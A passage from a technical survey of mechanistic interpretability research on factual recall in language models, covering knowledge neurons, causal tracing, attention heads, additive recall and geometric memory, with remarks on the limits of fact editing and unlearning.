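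Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole sensitive relations by zeroing the value vectors of the 20 neurons most often involved in each. They measured perplexity, which rises as the correct answers become less probable. For place of birth, perplexity roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1%. For citizenship, it rose from 28 to 38. The model's typical probability for the right country therefore fell from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38, so the edit erased very little of that relation.

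### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

The same search also finds neurons for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The search found the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Suppressing that neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected if it encodes grammatical number.

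It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can grammatically go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons capture "token expression patterns", meaning which words tend to appear together, rather than linguistic or factual knowledge. They also call the effect weak, since suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. In results they cite from other researchers, editing knowledge neurons installed a new factual answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

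The first part of this critique carries more weight than the second. A few neurons seldom determine the model's answer, which is evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in those neurons, but it is also what we would expect if the fact were spread over many more. The memory reading is compatible with grammar and facts sharing a mechanism, since an associative memory can store any regularity. Whether a stored association counts as knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined, and anyone who wants to delete a birthplace from a model has to delete the association either way.

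Other researchers still use these neurons as a tool. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that models often fail to recall a fact they need partway through a reasoning problem, and that using the neurons to strengthen recall improved the reasoning. This shows that the neurons influence recall, but not that they store the facts.

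*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the attribution method on 20 prompts in one layer of a small model, with more damaging results. Eight neurons scored near the top on at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that steer the model towards or away from common function words, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, the reverse of what Dai and colleagues saw. In this account, changing one of these neurons redirects the model's output, but the neuron doesn't store the fact.

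The sample is small, and relations in BERT share almost no neurons, which suggests that the two models differ. Still, when any method finds neurons by their effect on the output, those neurons may influence the answer without storing the fact.

### Many facts per neuron

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is the most determined attempt to find out how neurons store facts. The model Pythia 2.8B had to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. Since a name gives little clue to a sport, the model must have memorised the answers.

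The earliest attention layers bring the athlete's first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then process the combined name, and after layer 6 a linear probe can read off the sport. When the researchers kept only these five MLPs from the early network, the model still identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of two-token names.

The simplest way to store such facts would be to give each athlete a neuron. With inputs that are 1 when a name is present and 0 otherwise, the activation

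f(Michael + Jordan − 1)

is positive only for the full name. A large model probably knows more facts than it has neurons, however. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons. Sharing them costs little, because a model never has to recall the sports of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, so a neuron that serves both men rarely has to serve them together. This is superposition at the level of neurons. For example, f(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1) responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It also responds to the unwanted combination Tim Jordan, a form of cross-talk.

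Many imperfect neurons can together give a reliable answer. Suppose ten neurons respond to Michael Jordan. Each also responds to a different second athlete and adds one point for each of its two athletes' sports. If the ten other athletes are spread evenly over the three sports, basketball gets about 13.3 points and the other two sports get about 3.3 each. Switching off any one neuron leaves basketball far ahead. Switching off all ten removes Jordan's sport, but it also takes one neuron from each of the other athletes.

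A later post in the series, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether Pythia works in this way, with each neuron reading the names directly and writing facts directly, and found that it does not. Blocking the connections between the five MLPs damaged recall, so the layers build on one another's results. The team also measured how much each neuron contributed to nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron that simply responded to Jordan should contribute about equally to every fact about him, but the contributions to different facts were almost uncorrelated, except between two facts whose answers were both years.

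In the team's alternative, early layers would scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, so that Tim Jordan no longer resembled Michael Jordan, and later layers would look up the code. The MLPs do represent a full name differently from the sum of its parts, and the difference is much larger than in the same layers with shuffled weights. But pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport in the early layers, and a probe could predict the sport with 50% accuracy before layer 2 (chance is 33%), with accuracy rising fairly smoothly from there. A mixed version, in which layers scramble and look up at the same time, fits the data, but the team found it extremely hard to test.

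One readable neuron, in layer 5, distinguished baseball players from the others well. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, the neuron also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

After six to seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues largely gave up on the neuron-level explanation. They came to think there may be nothing more to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help work out what George Brett plays, so meaningful intermediate steps would not help a network memorise both facts. A great many dense sets of weights can reproduce the lookup table, and any of them will do. Small models that the team trained on pairs of integers with arbitrary labels were no easier to interpret. They therefore recommend treating the early MLPs as a closed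 box that takes in a name and outputs a vector from which later layers can read the person's attributes.

They acknowledge that many explanations could fit their data, because they had only 1,500 facts for the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers. If they are right, there is no short list of neurons that someone could delete to remove the model's knowledge of one athlete's sport, even when it is quite clear which layers supply it.

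### Beyond single neurons

Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and comes from models that are small by current standards. Since then, the claim that MLPs store facts has held up better than the claim that a few neurons store each fact. Garcia and colleagues still regard the work on neurons and editing as strong evidence that MLPs store facts.

Some researchers have responded to superposition by analyzing learned units instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder instead approximates an entire MLP, using a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at once. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each unit contributed to the others and to the output on a given prompt. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues drew one for a question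 about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found separate groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin.

The same groups appear among ordinary neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the question through Llama 3.1 8B, found 257 neurons with high attribution, and sorted 23 of them into six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. They also replaced integrated gradients, the method used to identify knowledge neurons, because it tends to be noisy in deep networks. With a newer attribution method, about 200 neurons could account almost completely for the model's choice of singular or plural verbs.

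The descriptions of these neurons show how much they share. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group responds to words ending in "un". The most influential neuron in another group responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. Arora and colleagues rescaled that neuron alone and made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 questions. The neuron serves a relation rather than a single fact, which fits Dai and colleagues' finding that facts with the same relation share neurons.

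It is less clear whether learned features improve on neurons. Ye and colleagues compared the two on a standard set of interpretability tests in five models and found similar scores. Most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitated, so the transcoder may be adding structure that the MLP lacks. The tests are also lenient. One measures how well a few units can detect a property of the text. The neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83 on it and the autoencoder 0.85, but a model with random weights scored 0.80.

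The best recent evidence for neurons with a specific role concerns people and places. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to varied prompts about each of 200 well-known subjects. In 99% of cases, that neuron was in the first six layers. For the subjects tested, the same neuron usually turned up when the name was misspelled, abbreviated or in another language. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut a score for recall of facts about him from 1 to 0.12 and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. There was a selective effect of this kind for 131 of the 200 subjects.

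They then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for a known subject, and switched on one neuron. The correct answer reached the model's top five in 63.3% of 109 cases, compared with 1.8% when they used another subject's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each subject, so the 63.3% figure is probably somewhat high. The effects were much weaker in models from other families. Even in Qwen, some neurons serve more than one subject. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares its neuron with Helen of Troy.

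Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to facts that the model stores elsewhere. When a neuron that identifies Obama activates, later parts of the network can retrieve the names of his wife, party and birthplace. Disabling the neuron would therefore suppress those facts without erasing them, and anyone who restored its signal could recover them.

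## How a fact is recalled across layers and attention heads

Once a model has identified a subject, it must look up facts about it and bring the right one to the position where it predicts the next word. Researchers have followed these steps by interfering with models as they process prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the answer is "Italy". The two positions that matter most are the last token of "Colosseum", where the model first has the whole name, and "of", where it makes its prediction.

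### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs one prompt three times. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers put back the saved activation at one layer and one position. With P as the probability of the right answer, they calculate

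total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

They traced 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its output from them.

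Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Restoring the clean vector at the subject's last token could have a large effect even if that vector contains only the name and later layers look up the answer. To test this, the researchers restored a clean vector but held the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Doing the same to attention produced no such pattern. An early vector therefore needs further MLP processing to affect the answer, but some layers later most of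 that processing is complete.

Some facts don't follow the average pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", presumably because the title suggests France. The model may therefore have guessed without recalling anything about her.

### Lookup and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked parts of the computation to work out the order of the steps in recall. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts per model, using only facts that the model got right.

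One experiment stopped the last position from attending to the subject over nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation, cut it by 35–45% at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

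The vector at the subject's last token changes a great deal through the layers. Geva and colleagues read it with the logit lens and measured what share of the 50 top-ranked tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's input embeddings in GPT-2. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

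This is the lookup stage, in which mostly early and middle MLPs add a subject's attributes to its representation. In the Colosseum prompt, the relation comes after the subject, so the model has to retrieve many attributes before the prompt specifies which one is needed. However, the Wikipedia measure counts any word associated with the subject, so it doesn't show that the vector contains that many separate facts.

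In the next stage, extraction, later layers pick out the requested attribute. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to what each attention layer added at the last position, and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. When attention produced the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on the lookup, since the extraction rate fell by up to 50% when the researchers gave attention the subject's vectors from earlier layers.

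### Recall as a sum

It would be natural to suppose that the relation works like a query, which selects "Italy" from everything the model has looked up about the Colosseum. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of recall involves less selection than this. They used direct logit attribution, which relies on the fact that the final vector is a sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. The score of answer a is then approximately

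logit(a) ≈ Σ_c u_a · c

where u_a is the unembedding vector of the answer and c runs over the outputs of the heads and MLP layers at the last position. They also divided each head's output according to the tokens it came from. On 106 handwritten prompts for Pythia 2.8B, they identified four kinds of contributor. The shares in the table are averages over all prompts and leave out several components that lower the score.

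| Contributor | Where its information comes from | What it favours in the Colosseum prompt | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Mostly the subject | Attributes of the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | Mostly the relation | Countries in general | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy, along with other countries | 27% |
| MLP layers | The last position | Countries in general | 30% |

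Subject heads often add attributes irrelevant to the question. A head that extracts "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the question is about his country. When applied to the Colosseum, a head that names athletes' sports produced "fight". Relation heads have the opposite limitation, because they raise the scores of many country names by amounts that hardly depend on the subject.

Each contribution is weak evidence, but only the right answer gets support from all of them. Suppose the subject heads add two points to Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add two points to Italy, Albania and Spain. Italy then has four points and the others have two. After softmax, this two-point lead makes Italy e², or about seven, times as probable as each of the others. The real model's ranking is consistent with this. Its top three tokens were "Italy", which fits both the subject and the relation;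 "Albania", which fits only the relation; and "Rome", which fits only the subject.

How much each component contributes varies by relation. When Chughtai and colleagues removed what the subject heads added directly to the logits, the model's loss rose by 250% for the country a landmark is in, but by only 17% for the sport an athlete plays. For sports, removing the MLP contribution raised the loss by 483%.

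These results are compatible with those of Geva and colleagues, who measured the output of a whole attention layer. That output is a sum over heads, so it can point clearly to "Italy" even if no single head does. The two accounts differ on how much the relation guides attention towards the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases where it does, all involving countries. Their sample is small, though, and the boundaries between their types of head are partly arbitrary. In a larger model, Pythia 6.9B, some relation heads favoured the right answer. Information about the subject had already moved to the relation's tokens, and blocking that movement removed the preference in the one head they tested.

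Researchers should also account for additive recall when they choose how to measure recall. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) extends causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs in a layer but use only a few for each token. Its score is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, such as "Virginia" minus "Milan". A component that raised the logits of all place names equally would score zero, even though it raises the right answer relative to every word that isn't a place.

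### Two memories in attention

Attention is an associative memory in two different senses. In one sense, it retrieves information from the current prompt. The model computes a query q at the current position, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each position that it can attend to. With d as the length of the query, a head's result is

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where w = softmax(q·k₁/√d, …, q·kₙ/√d)

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, compare this to human memory, with the query as the cue, the keys as an index and the values as the content. Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, connected it to a modern version of Hopfield's network. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and ξ is the network's current state, one update is

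ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

where β controls how sharply the network favours the closest pattern. With the query as the state, the keys as the patterns and β = 1/√d, the softmax weights are exactly those of attention. The Hopfield network returns a blend of the patterns themselves, while attention returns the same blend of their values.

The softmax reduces cross-talk. In the store of three capitals, the cue "France" returned 0.6 Lima + 0.8 Rome + 1 Paris. Passing those similarities through a softmax with β = 10 gives about 0.02 Lima + 0.12 Rome + 0.87 Paris.

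Dinh and colleagues tested their comparison by inserting the values from one prompt into another of the same length. The models tended to answer as if they had received the first prompt. This fits the idea that values carry the content, but the attention formula nearly guarantees this result, since everything that attention moves between positions passes through the values.

This memory lasts only as long as the prompt, while the other is stored in the weights. When a head attends to a token with vector x, it adds a multiple of W_O W_V x to the residual stream, where W_V and W_O are its value and output matrices. Their product is a fixed matrix, so it can store pairs as a sum of outer products, as Kohonen's memory did. Bietti and colleagues analysed a transformer's weight matrices this way in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), and the capacity results of Nichani and colleagues apply to the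 same matrices.

Geva and colleagues found signs that attention heads in the extraction stage of trained models store some associations themselves. They used each head's matrices to compute a score for every pair of tokens, then looked at the prompts where attention had produced the answer. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens for part of the subject's name. In GPT-2, these mappings from subject to answer involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used heads contained hundreds of them. The method is approximate because it uses a token's original embedding, whereas the head receives a vector that earlier layers have changed.

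### How context changes what a model recalls

In an associative memory, anything that resembles a stored key can act as a cue, whether or not it is relevant. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can behave this way. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but if the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago", it answers "Chicago". The added sentence is true and would not confuse a person. LLaMA-7B gave the same wrong answer, but only after the sentence was repeated several times.

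The researchers then put sentences that mention a wrong answer, such as "Do not think of Guam", before thousands of factual prompts. The model preferred the wrong answer on a larger share of prompts, and that share rose further with each repetition. Mentioning the right answer had the opposite effect. The model could partly be copying a word from the prompt, but copying can't fully explain why mentioning "France" also shifted answers towards "French".

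To study a possible mechanism, Jiang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on an artificial task. Each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no features, and the model has to identify a missing token from others that resemble it. They proved that a value matrix of the form

W_V = Σₜ eₜ(Σₛ eₛ)ᵀ

can solve this task, where eₜ is the embedding of token t and the inner sum runs over the tokens that differ from t in one feature. The key for each token is therefore a sum of its closest relatives, and any of them partly cues it. Every related word in the context adds to the score, much like a vote. When the researchers substituted this matrix for the learned one, accuracy did not fall significantly. When they mixed in more and more tokens that pointed to a different answer, the model increasingly gave that answer.

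A transformer with one layer and no MLP can show that this mechanism would produce the effect, but not that it does so in a large model. The language models in the experiments are also small and old by current standards. Still, additive recall would predict the effect, because a word in the context needs only to add enough to a rival's score to change the answer. Likewise, a helpful context may be enough to bring back an answer that unlearning has left just below its rivals.

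### Self-repair

Switching off a component to find out what it does can underestimate its role, because later layers may compensate for the loss. Suppose a head adds two points to the right answer's score, and that when it is missing, later layers add 1.5 points more than usual. Switching it off then lowers the score by only half a point. This self-repair occurs in factual recall, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) called it the Hydra effect.

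In their measurements, Chughtai and colleagues removed only what a component adds directly to the logits. Later layers still received the component's normal output, so they had nothing to compensate for. When a developer changes a head's weights, however, later layers receive the altered output and may compensate for part of the change.

### Differences between models

Most of the evidence above comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs again had the largest effects at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had larger effects than the MLPs.

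A follow-up test did not support this difference. When Choe and colleagues restored a clean vector but kept early attention corrupted, the Qwen models lost very little, while the same test on the MLPs of GPT and LLaMA caused large losses. They concluded that the test does not suppress attention enough. They instead set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero and reported that attention contributed more than the MLPs in the Qwen models.

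A year later, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found a smaller difference. Park and Jo traced larger versions of LLaMA and Qwen, with seven to eight billion parameters, and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In all four, the main site of recall was the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Early attention also contributed, though less, in Qwen and in Dream, the diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights. Recall was more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

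Early attention may also matter without storing the fact. In Pythia, early attention assembles an athlete's full name, and restoring its output would restore the name. This would also fit the follow-up result, since a vector containing the whole name would depend little on further attention. Meng and colleagues saw stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, and suggested either that attention stores more in those models or that they must assemble the name more quickly because they have fewer layers. Qwen seems to rely more on early attention, but it's not clear that it stores facts there.

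The path can also vary within one model. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares prompts that require recalling a fact with prompts that only require completing a common phrase. In GPT-2 XL, attention moves the relevant information to the last token in both cases, but at different layers on average. A fact that also occurs in a well-known sentence might therefore reach the output by either path.

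### Several routes to one answer

These experiments suggest that "Italy" can reach the output by several routes. The MLPs may add it to the Colosseum's representation, from which subject heads extract it. A head may link the name to the country through its own value and output matrices. Information about the subject may also travel through the relation's tokens. Nobody has shown that all of these routes operate for every fact, but editing one may not block the others.

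The mechanisms that recall a fact also seem to work in only one direction. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is because the steps that lead from A to B don't help in getting from B to A. If a model learned both directions from its training text, erasing one may leave the other. For example, a model that can no longer give the Colosseum's location might still output "the Colosseum" when prompted for a famous monument in Italy.

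Because recall is additive, a partial change is easy to mistake for removal. Suppose an unlearning method stops the subject heads and mixed heads from reading the Colosseum's representation. The relation heads and the MLPs at the last position would still make countries more likely answers, so the model would probably name a country, but often the wrong one. However, the early MLPs would still add "Italy" to the Colosseum's representation whenever the name appeared.

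## Facts stored in the arrangement of representations

In the store of three capitals, the vector for France was only a label, and another vector would have worked about as well, because the matrix held the link to Paris. But a language model learns its embeddings along with its other weights, and training can move them to positions that improve its predictions. On a rival account, facts are stored in the resulting arrangement, where the positions of the vectors encode how entities are related. In such a geometric memory, a fact may have no separate entry to delete.

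### Scores from a matrix and scores from positions

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, treat a body of facts as a graph, with entities as points and facts as links between them. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of entity u. An associative memory scores entity v as the continuation of u by

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v)

where W is a sum of outer products, one for each link. The embeddings are random or orthogonal, so the score is high only for pairs that occurred together in training. The simplest geometric memory has no W:

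score(u, v) = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

Training then has to give linked entities representations with high inner products. Entities several links apart also end up closer together than unconnected ones, although no training example mentioned them together.

For example, suppose the training text links the Colosseum to Rome and Rome to Italy, and separately links the Eiffel Tower to Paris and Paris to France. A lookup with orthogonal embeddings gives the Colosseum a score of 1 for Rome and 0 for both Italy and France. A geometric memory could place the Colosseum at (0.59, 0), Rome at (0.84, 0) and Italy at (0.59, 0), with the three French entities at the same distances along the other axis. The Colosseum then scores 0.50 with Rome, 0.35 with Italy and 0 with France. The geometric memory links the Colosseum to the right country, although the training text never stated that link. However, it records the training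 facts less exactly, because direct and indirect links differ only in the size of their scores.

Deleting a fact also has different effects in the two stores. Subtracting one outer product from the lookup removes the link between the Colosseum and Rome and changes no other link, but moving the Colosseum's representation in the geometric store until its score with Rome is zero also brings its score with Italy to zero.

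### The path-star experiment

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested which kind of memory a trained model uses by giving it a task that a lookup should fail to solve. They used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central point. A transformer trained from scratch had to memorise every link in both directions. It also had to list a whole path, starting from the centre, when given the point at its far end. The training data included this second task for 75% of the paths, and the model saw the remaining paths only as individual links.

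The first step is the hard part, because the model must choose among all the centre's neighbours. After that, it only has to follow links. In the strictest version, the researchers trained the model on the first step alone, so it got no hints from the rest of the path. On graphs with up to 50,000 points, accuracy on unseen paths was as high as 100%, while random guessing among d paths would be right 1/d of the time. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded.

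If the model used lookups, it would have to trace the path back from its end one link at a time, without writing down the points in between. Training rewards only the final result, so on a path of ten links, a chain with one wrong lookup scores no better than a chain with nine, and the gradient gives no direction for improvement. The researchers argue that learning time should therefore grow exponentially with the length of the path. They haven't proved this for this task, but models whose embeddings were frozen at random values failed the task.

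A geometric memory makes the first step easy. If all the points on a path have similar embeddings, the model can choose the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is closest to that of the given endpoint. The trained models' embeddings were arranged this way, with each endpoint closer to the first point of its own path than to the first points of other paths.

### Why the arrangement is hard to explain

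Models that had trained only on individual links organised their embeddings in the same way, so the path-finding task was not needed to produce this arrangement. After further training on the first step alone, these models also did well on unseen paths.

The models also had enough capacity for a lookup. When their embeddings were frozen and nothing else was changed, small models memorised their graphs associatively. The lookup was also quicker to learn, forming within two training steps on small graphs, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. Finally, the geometric arrangement is hardly more compact, since a lookup needs at most about twice as much storage for sparse graphs such as the path-star.

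Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this the memorization puzzle and partly answer it. They studied a simpler network with no layer between its embeddings and its output, so it has no W to use as a lookup. During training, the network kept the graph's strongest eigenvectors, which describe the graph's large-scale layout, while the weaker ones faded. The positions in the Colosseum example come from the strongest eigenvector of each chain. This explains where the information about distant links comes from, but not why a deeper network that could use a lookup moves towards a similar arrangement.

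The graphs in these experiments are artificial, and the models are small or medium-sized. The researchers think a transformer ends up with a mixture of associative and geometric memory, and they don't know how to separate the two in a deep network. They think the associative account is enough for unrelated facts, and that the geometry matters when facts depend on one another.

### Subject vectors that contain their answers

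A path-star graph has one kind of link, whereas a person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, analyse N subjects with R relations each. The answers come from one shared list of N entities and are assigned at random, so a model can't infer any of them from a pattern. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all NR facts with embeddings of dimension

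d = 6R log₂N + 1

The dimension therefore grows only by a fixed amount each time the number of subjects doubles.

The proof gives each possible answer a code of 6 log₂N numbers, each +1 or −1. Random codes of this length are different enough to tell apart. A subject's embedding consists of the codes for its R answers, followed by a zero. The embedding of relation j has zeros in place of the codes and j at the end. Attention adds the two vectors, so the MLP receives the codes for all the subject's answers and the number of the relation in the question.

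The MLP then has to let one block through. For each number v in block ℓ, it computes

relu(v − 2|j − ℓ|) − relu(−v − 2|j − ℓ|)

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. In the block that matches the question, ℓ equals j and the result is v. In every other block, the formula subtracts at least 2 from a number no larger than 1, so both terms are zero. The MLP has stored nothing about any subject. It works as a selector, and the facts are in the subject embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version with no MLP, in which R attention heads do the selecting.

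The counting argument that limits every memory also applies to this construction. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, there are 65,536 facts of 12 bits each, or about 790,000 bits. The subject embeddings in the proof have 1,152 signs each, or about 4.7 million bits in total, six times the minimum. The construction stores the facts in the embedding table, whereas the results of Nichani and colleagues for random embeddings store them in the MLP or attention weights.

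### Testing whether the MLP only selects

To test whether gradient descent finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise 16 relations perfectly, but with embeddings frozen at random values, the models needed 512. In a second experiment with 8 relations and an MLP of fixed width, the dimension needed with learned embeddings rose by a roughly constant amount for each doubling of N, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N.

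The learned subject embeddings also contained the answers. For each relation, a linear map fitted on some subjects predicted the answers for the other subjects almost perfectly. With frozen embeddings, the same method did no better than chance. The researchers then changed a subject's embedding just enough to alter the linear map's prediction for one relation. The model generally gave the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the others.

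The swap test is the strongest evidence that the MLP stores no facts. The researchers froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated subject vectors that would make the existing readouts return the new answers. They put these vectors into the embedding table without further training. The frozen MLP then correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. An MLP that had memorised the old facts should have done no better than chance, and accuracy was near chance in the models trained with frozen embeddings.

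Errors also help tell the accounts apart. If a model has too few dimensions, the blocks for different relations must overlap, and the selector should let through a mixture of answers. The model should then tend to answer a different question about the subject, such as giving an occupation instead of a birthplace, or confuse entities with similar vectors. In models with 24 to 48 dimensions, 84–89% of errors were of these two kinds. Answers to a different question about the right subject made up 78–84% of all errors, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Among models that were right a little over half the time, such mix-ups made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen ones.

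When the 48-dimensional model was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. A geometric memory can therefore give a wrong answer while still ranking the right one near the top. Subtracting a quarter of the Paris term had the same effect on the store of three capitals.

### Reading attributes from pretrained models

If subject vectors in a large language model also contain their answers, a simple function should be able to read them off. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, had already tried this with 47 relations in GPT-J. They approximated everything the model computes between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and its final vector o by

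o ≈ βWs + b

with one matrix W and one offset b per relation, both derived from eight examples, and a scaling factor β. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For the CEOs of companies, no linear method they tried agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J knew the CEOs of 69 companies.

They also used the formula in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they calculated what to add to his vector and put the edited vector into the model. Where the formula fitted well, this changed the answer about as reliably as substituting the vector of an actual guitarist. In another test, they misled GPT-J with prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model almost never gave the true answer, but when they applied the formula to the subject's vector ("England" in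 this example), the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five newer models, including Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, for 42 relations about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Each probe was trained to predict the output embedding of the answer's first token, then tested on subjects that were not in its training set. For each subject, a probe scored 1 if it ranked the right token first, 1/2 if second, and so on. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. They repeated the test in three models on T-REx, a collection that matches Wikipedia text with a database of facts, using only facts that each model could recall. The probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer.

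These probes show that the information is present, but not how specific it is. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the linear map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. For example, the map from a capital to its country and the map from a dish to its country both extract a general "country of" property. On unseen examples from 79 relations, the maps were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for guessing the most common answer. A probe that reads "France" from a person's name may therefore be detecting a general association with France, perhaps from the name itself, rather than a stored fact about citizenship.

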